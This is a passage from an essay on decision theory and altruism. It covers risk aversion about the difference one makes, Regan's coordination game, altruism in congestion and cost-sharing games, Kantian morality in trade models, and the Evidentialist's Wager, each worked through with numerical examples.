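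Jacinta's mistake disappears if we measure the difference she makes by comparing what happens when she acts with what would have happened if she had done nothing. On this measure, she does better by letting Abdullah go. But an agent that wants to make a large difference can still have strange wishes. Suppose Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die, and if it is mild, he will save two and one will die. He hopes it is severe because he would then save more people. Greaves and colleagues note that this wish can't lead him to act badly, because he has no control over the landslide. If he could control it, the deaths would count as part of the difference he made.

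When the agent is uncertain, its choices can go wrong too. Take a bet on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome if the agent does nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Outcome if the agent acts | 11 | 1 |
| Difference the agent makes | +11 | −9 |

Acting gives an even chance of 11 or 1, and doing nothing gives an even chance of 10 or 0. Acting is at least as likely as doing nothing to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels, which decision theorists call *stochastic dominance*. An agent that cares only about how good the outcome is should therefore act, however cautious it is. But an agent that looks at the bottom row and counts losses double gets 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 18 = −3.5, so it does nothing.

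Greaves and colleagues prove that every agent that is risk-averse about the difference it makes will sometimes choose a dominated option, as long as tiny changes in value don't cause jumps in its preferences. In their proof, doing nothing yields 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One option adds 10 either way, and the other adds nothing on heads and 20 on tails. Both options lead to an even chance of 10 or 20, so they are equally good for the world, but the risk-averse agent strictly prefers the sure difference of 10. It still has that preference if we add a small enough bonus to the other option, which then dominates the one it chooses.

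An agent that maximises the *expected* difference avoids this problem. The expected difference is the expected outcome of an option minus the expected outcome of doing nothing. The amount subtracted is the same for every option, so the agent ranks its options exactly as a benevolent agent does. In the coin example, acting has an expected difference of +1, so the agent acts.

Many donors seem to be cautious about the difference they themselves make. Mustafa, another character in the paper, has $1,000 for charity and thinks that each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that he achieves nothing might fall to 25%. This gives him a reason to split only if he minds the risk of his own gift failing, because splitting doesn't make the world as a whole less risky.

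Several cautious agents can also do less good together than they could have. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing 0.1 of a life, or a risky one, which is equally likely to save four lives or none. The risks are linked so that if both choose the risky project, exactly one succeeds and four lives are saved for certain. But if each is cautious enough about his own contribution, both choose the safe project, and the total good is equivalent to saving 3.8 lives.

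One defence of these preferences is that they make a person's life more meaningful. If a donor gives up a great deal for a project that achieves nothing, the sacrifice may seem pointless. Greaves and colleagues accept that people can have moral reasons other than benevolence. But if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, they find it incoherent to seek it through preferences that work against benevolence.

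Another defence is that donors often have a fair idea of what their gift will do but almost none of how good the world will be overall, so caution about the gift may be the best rule they can follow. This is reasonable when donors can't fill in the rest of the table. In the coin example, the agent knows the whole table, so ignoring the first two rows is a mistake.

*Better difference-making views* tries to repair the approach. One proposal is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before subtracting. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, acting gives 1 and 11, and both differences are +1, so the agent acts. The essay concedes that this loses some of the idea's appeal, because +1 is not the difference the agent would make with either result of the coin flip. It also objects to singling out inaction as the baseline, because almost any act might cause one distant tornado and prevent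 another, and an agent that gives extra weight to the harm it causes will tend to do nothing.

For an altruistic goal, it seems better to define the utility function over outcomes. The agent can still calculate differences as a shortcut, as long as it applies any caution to the outcomes rather than to the differences.

### Good intentions, poor result

Rio and Renzo did badly because each cared about his own contribution. Agents who care only about the outcome can do badly too. The philosopher Donald Regan discussed a game like this one in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980):

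| | Carl chooses A | Carl chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann chooses B** | 0 | 6 |

Each number is the total good, which is all that Ann and Carl care about. If Ann is sure that Carl will choose B, she should choose B too, since choosing A would reduce the total from 6 to 0. Carl reasons the same way about her. Their choices form a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The total is 4 lower than it could have been, even though both agents have true beliefs and pursue the right goal without error.

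Greaves and colleagues prove that if agents have the same utility function and the same probabilities, any combination of choices with the highest expected utility is an equilibrium. The agents all assign the same expected utility to each combination, so if one of them could do better by changing only its own choice, the new combination would have a higher expected utility than the highest, which is impossible. The best plan is therefore stable once the agents have settled on it, but sharing a goal does not ensure that they will. Ann should choose A only if she thinks the probability p that Carl will choose A satisfies 10p > 6(1 − p), which means p must be above 3/8.

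A phone call would be enough here, because once both agents have said they will choose A, neither has any reason to go back on it. For agents who can't agree on a plan by phone, Regan proposed that each should be ready to cooperate with whoever else is ready, find out who that is, and then do its part in the group's best plan, given what everyone outside the group is doing. This adds a procedure to the goal that is not part of any list of values for outcomes.

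The guarantee also fails if the agents differ in their attitude to risk. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Hong and Liu both want to save as many lives as possible, but Hong is cautious and Liu is risk-neutral. With the small quantities in their table set to 1, the numbers of lives saved on heads and tails are:

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Hong chooses A** | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
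| **Hong chooses B** | 98 for certain | 49 or 149 |

Whatever the other does, B gives Liu a higher average and gives Hong much less risk for a slightly lower average. Both therefore choose B and, on heads or tails, save one life fewer than if both had chosen A. Assigning different probabilities can have the same effect, so benevolent agents who disagree about the facts can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each one's best choice leads to a result that both consider worse.

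### When a little altruism makes things worse

Most altruists give other people less weight than they give themselves. The economist Kenneth Corts showed in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) that a group of these partial altruists can do worse than a group of egoists.

A constructed example shows one way this can happen. Carl can save his money or spend it, and Ann then decides whether to support him. If he saves, each ends up with a welfare of 10. If he spends and Ann doesn't help, he has 3 and she has 10. If he spends and she helps, he has 13 and she has 6.

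| Weight each puts on the other | Would Ann help? | What Carl does | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Saves | 20 |
| 0.5 | Yes | Spends | 19 |
| 1 | Yes | Saves | 20 |

If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.5, helping is worth 6 + 6.5 = 12.5 to Ann and refusing is worth 10 + 1.5 = 11.5, so she would help. Carl knows this, so spending is worth 13 + 3 = 16 to him and saving is worth 10 + 5 = 15, and he spends. Two egoists avoid the loss because Carl believes Ann would refuse, and two full altruists avoid it because Carl won't exploit her.

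Computer scientists have measured such losses in congestion games, which model traffic on roads and computer networks. They use the *price of anarchy*, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as central planning. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give each player the perceived cost

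(1 − α) × own cost + α × everyone's total cost.

An α of 0 is an egoist and an α of 1 is an agent who minimises the total. (Weighted this way, the total includes the player's own cost, unlike in Ledyard's formula.) They report an earlier result by Ioannis Caragiannis and others that the price of anarchy for linear congestion games is

(5 + 4α) ÷ (2 + α).

The worst-case value rises from 2.5 for egoists to 3 for full altruists. The result assumes a finite number of players who all have the same degree of altruism, α, and each choose a set of roads. It also assumes that the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of players using it. Since the formula gives the worst case over all such games, it doesn't imply that altruism would slow traffic in any particular city.

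Altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse because it makes people reluctant to leave a bad arrangement. Suppose ten neighbours share an old internet line that costs $1,500 a year, or $150 each, and a new line would cost $100 in total. An egoist would switch alone, paying $100 instead of $150, and the others would follow until everyone was on the new line for $10. If each neighbour instead has an α of 0.5, staying has a perceived cost of 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 1,500 = $825. Switching alone raises the total bill to $1,600, because the others still have to pay for the old line, so its perceived cost is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1,600 = $850. All ten neighbours therefore keep the old line.

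This is a small example of what Chen and colleagues call a cost-sharing game. They prove that with n players the price of anarchy in such games can reach n ÷ (1 − α), so for ten players it can reach 10 if they are egoists and 20 if α is 0.5. The new line is also an equilibrium for the altruistic neighbours, which fits their finding that the best equilibrium tends to improve as altruism rises. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) shows that the best equilibrium in linear congestion games costs at most 1.58 times the minimum if players are egoists, and exactly the minimum if they weigh themselves and others equally. If players care only about others, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

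In some games altruism also improves the worst equilibrium. If every player picks a single road (or a single machine for a job) from the same list, the price of anarchy is at most 4 ÷ (3 + α). This bound is 1.33 for egoists and 1 for full altruists. Chen and colleagues also show that in these games a mixed population does better the more full altruists it contains.

In other networks, having some altruists can make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows this for traffic in which some drivers, such as benevolent self-driving cars, are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and disappears as the share approaches zero or one. It is also greater when delays rise more steeply as roads fill up.

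An altruist can do harm by trying to help if other people react to her choice. Suppose Ann drives along the high street, where she delays three other drivers by 2 minutes each. The bypass would take her 3 minutes longer, and she would delay Carl, who drives there, by 2 minutes. If she switched, the three drivers would gain 6 minutes in total and Ann and Carl would lose 5, so an impartial Ann switches, though a selfish Ann would not. But Carl can also use a back lane, which normally takes him 1 minute longer than the bypass. Once Ann is on the bypass, the lane is quicker for him, so he moves there and delays ten people by a minute each. With Carl gone, the bypass takes Ann only 1 minute longer than the high street. Overall, the drivers on the high street gain 6 minutes and everyone else loses 12.

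Ann mistakenly treated Carl's route as fixed. If she had foreseen his response, she would have stayed where she was. After he moves, though, neither has a reason to move back, given what the other is doing.

It matters that Carl could not use the high street in this example. According to *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024), altruists are guaranteed to improve traffic if all drivers can use all roads, delays rise linearly, and the network has a particular simple structure (roughly, sections joined end to end, where each route through a section includes a stretch of road that no other route uses). The paper also covers other situations in which a large population chooses between two options. Altruists can't make things worse in these situations if welfare is a concave function of how many people choose each option, so its graph has no dips. Regan's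 game in a large population doesn't meet this condition, because welfare is high when everyone chooses A or everyone chooses B and lower in between.

### What if everyone did the same?

A different kind of concern might get Ann and Carl out of the worse equilibrium in Regan's game. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe an agent who asks what would happen if others acted as it does, an idea they connect with Immanuel Kant. Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, writes the agent's utility as

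(1 − κ) × (payoff given what the other person does) + κ × (payoff if the other person did the same as the agent).

The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality.

Suppose the numbers in Regan's table are now the payoffs each person receives, and Carl is going to choose B. Choosing B gives Ann (1 − κ) × 6 + κ × 6 = 6. Choosing A gives her (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 10 = 10κ, so she chooses A if κ is above 0.6. Two agents with κ above 0.6 always both choose A, the best outcome. Ordinary altruism doesn't change Ann's choice. Since both people get the same payoff, giving weight to Carl's multiplies every number in the table by the same amount, and B remains Ann's best reply to B.

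Choosing independently of what Carl does also has a drawback. If he chooses B whatever happens, a sufficiently Kantian Ann leaves each of them with 0 instead of 6. An altruist who knew Carl's choice in advance would also choose B.

In Rivero-Wildemauwe's trade model, even a little Kantian morality can do more good than a lot of altruism. Two people may trade an object, but they don't yet know who will be the seller. So each chooses in advance the price they would ask as the seller and the highest price they would pay as the buyer. They trade if the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's limit.

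Suppose the object costs the seller 4 and is worth 10 to the buyer, and Ann and Carl each ask for 12 when selling and pay at most 3 when buying. They never trade, although a trade would create a gain of 6. If both are selfish, neither can do better by changing their prices alone, since Ann would have to sell to Carl at 3 and lose 1, or buy from him at 12 and lose 2.

If Ann has a small positive κ, she also considers how she would do against someone with her own strategy, and finds that they wouldn't trade either. If she changes both her numbers to 5, she still doesn't trade with Carl, so her real payoff stays at zero. But she would now trade with someone like herself, for an average gain of 3. Since 3κ is positive however small κ is, she makes the change. Carl can then gain by buying from her or selling to her at 5, so he changes his numbers too.

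An altruist has no such reason to change her numbers, because the change helps nobody until Carl moves. She could still sell at a loss for his sake. If his limit as a buyer were 0, she would lose 4 and he would gain 10 from the sale, so she would sell only if her weight on his payoff were above 0.4. Rivero-Wildemauwe finds that inefficiencies can persist even with substantial altruism.

He also studies cases where only the buyer knows how much the object is worth to them, or only the seller knows its quality. If every possible trade is worth making, any κ between 0 and 1 rules out the inefficient equilibria. If low-quality goods cost more to provide than they are worth, only a high κ rules out those equilibria. Complete Kantians, with a κ of exactly 1, can fail to trade because they ignore each other's actual choices. If Ann uses 5 for both her numbers and Carl uses 9 for both of his, each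 would trade with a copy of themselves, but Ann won't buy from Carl.

A Kantian goal also needs a rule for what counts as doing the same. Buyers can't do what sellers do, so Rivero-Wildemauwe has people choose for both roles before they know which they will have. An agent that wants to help the Diazes would have to decide whether an aunt with less money and different information does "the same" by sending the same amount or the same share of her money.

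### Choices as evidence about other choices

If Ann reasons as a Kantian, she imagines Carl choosing as she does, whether or not he will. But if they think alike, he may in fact be likely to make the same choice, and decision theorists disagree about whether she should take this into account.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Ann can't affect Carl's choice, so on this theory she uses the same probabilities for it whichever act she is considering. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probabilities she would have if she learned that she had performed the act. In Regan's game, suppose Ann thinks that whatever she chooses, there is a 90% chance that Carl has chosen the same. She expects to choose B, so she puts only a 20% chance on his choosing A.

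| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | B |
| Evidential | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | A |

The two theories disagree here for the same reasons as in Newcomb's problem. Unlike a complete Kantian, an evidential agent who knew that Carl had chosen B would choose B too.

Correlations like this matter to an egoist only when the other person's choice affects the egoist. An altruist also cares how that choice affects strangers, even those it will never meet. The altruists in Armstrong's machine, who bet alongside identical copies of themselves, were a simple case. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Caspar Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Johannes Treutlein argue that this wider concern gives altruists a reason to act as evidential decision theory recommends, even if they think causal decision theory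 is probably right.

A version of Newcomb's problem with invented numbers illustrates the argument. An open box contains five doses of a medicine, each of which will save a life. A closed box contains ten doses if a predictor expected Ann to take only the closed box, and none otherwise. The predictor is right 80% of the time. According to causal decision theory, taking both boxes saves five more lives than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains. According to evidential decision theory, taking only the closed box saves 0.8 × 10 = 8 lives on average and taking both saves 0.2 × 10 + 5 = 7, so taking only the closed box is better.

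Ann gives evidential decision theory a 10% chance of being right. If she weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, she compares 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 with 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and takes both boxes.

Suppose the universe also contains 1,000 other people who face the same problem, too far away for Ann to affect, and some of them reason much as she does. If she leaves the open box, she should expect 100 more of them to leave theirs than if she takes both. By the evidential calculation, each of those 100 saves one more life on average. The evidential stakes rise from 1 life to 101, while the causal stakes remain at 5. She now compares 0.1 × 101 = 10.1 with 4.5, and leaves the open box. An egoist who wanted the medicine for himself would still take both, because the distant boxes don't help him.

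The main objection is that this way of weighing theories lets an improbable theory determine the choice. If Ann gives evidential decision theory only a 1% chance, the 1,000 distant people are not enough to change her choice, but 10,000 would be. In a large enough universe, any confidence above zero would be enough. Greaves and Ord's method for weighing theories of population has the same feature, since the total view wins as the number of lives grows. Someone who finds that unacceptable in population ethics has the same reason to reject it here. A defender can reply that the common scale is at least easier to justify here, because both theories count lives in the same way and differ only on how an act bears on them.

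The argument also depends on the figure of 100, and it is hard to see how Ann could estimate it. Some distant people may tend to do the opposite of what she does, or may face problems in which reasoning like hers leads to more deaths. If they balanced out the people who think like her, her choice would be no evidence about how many lives are saved elsewhere, and she would again be comparing 0.1 with 4.5.
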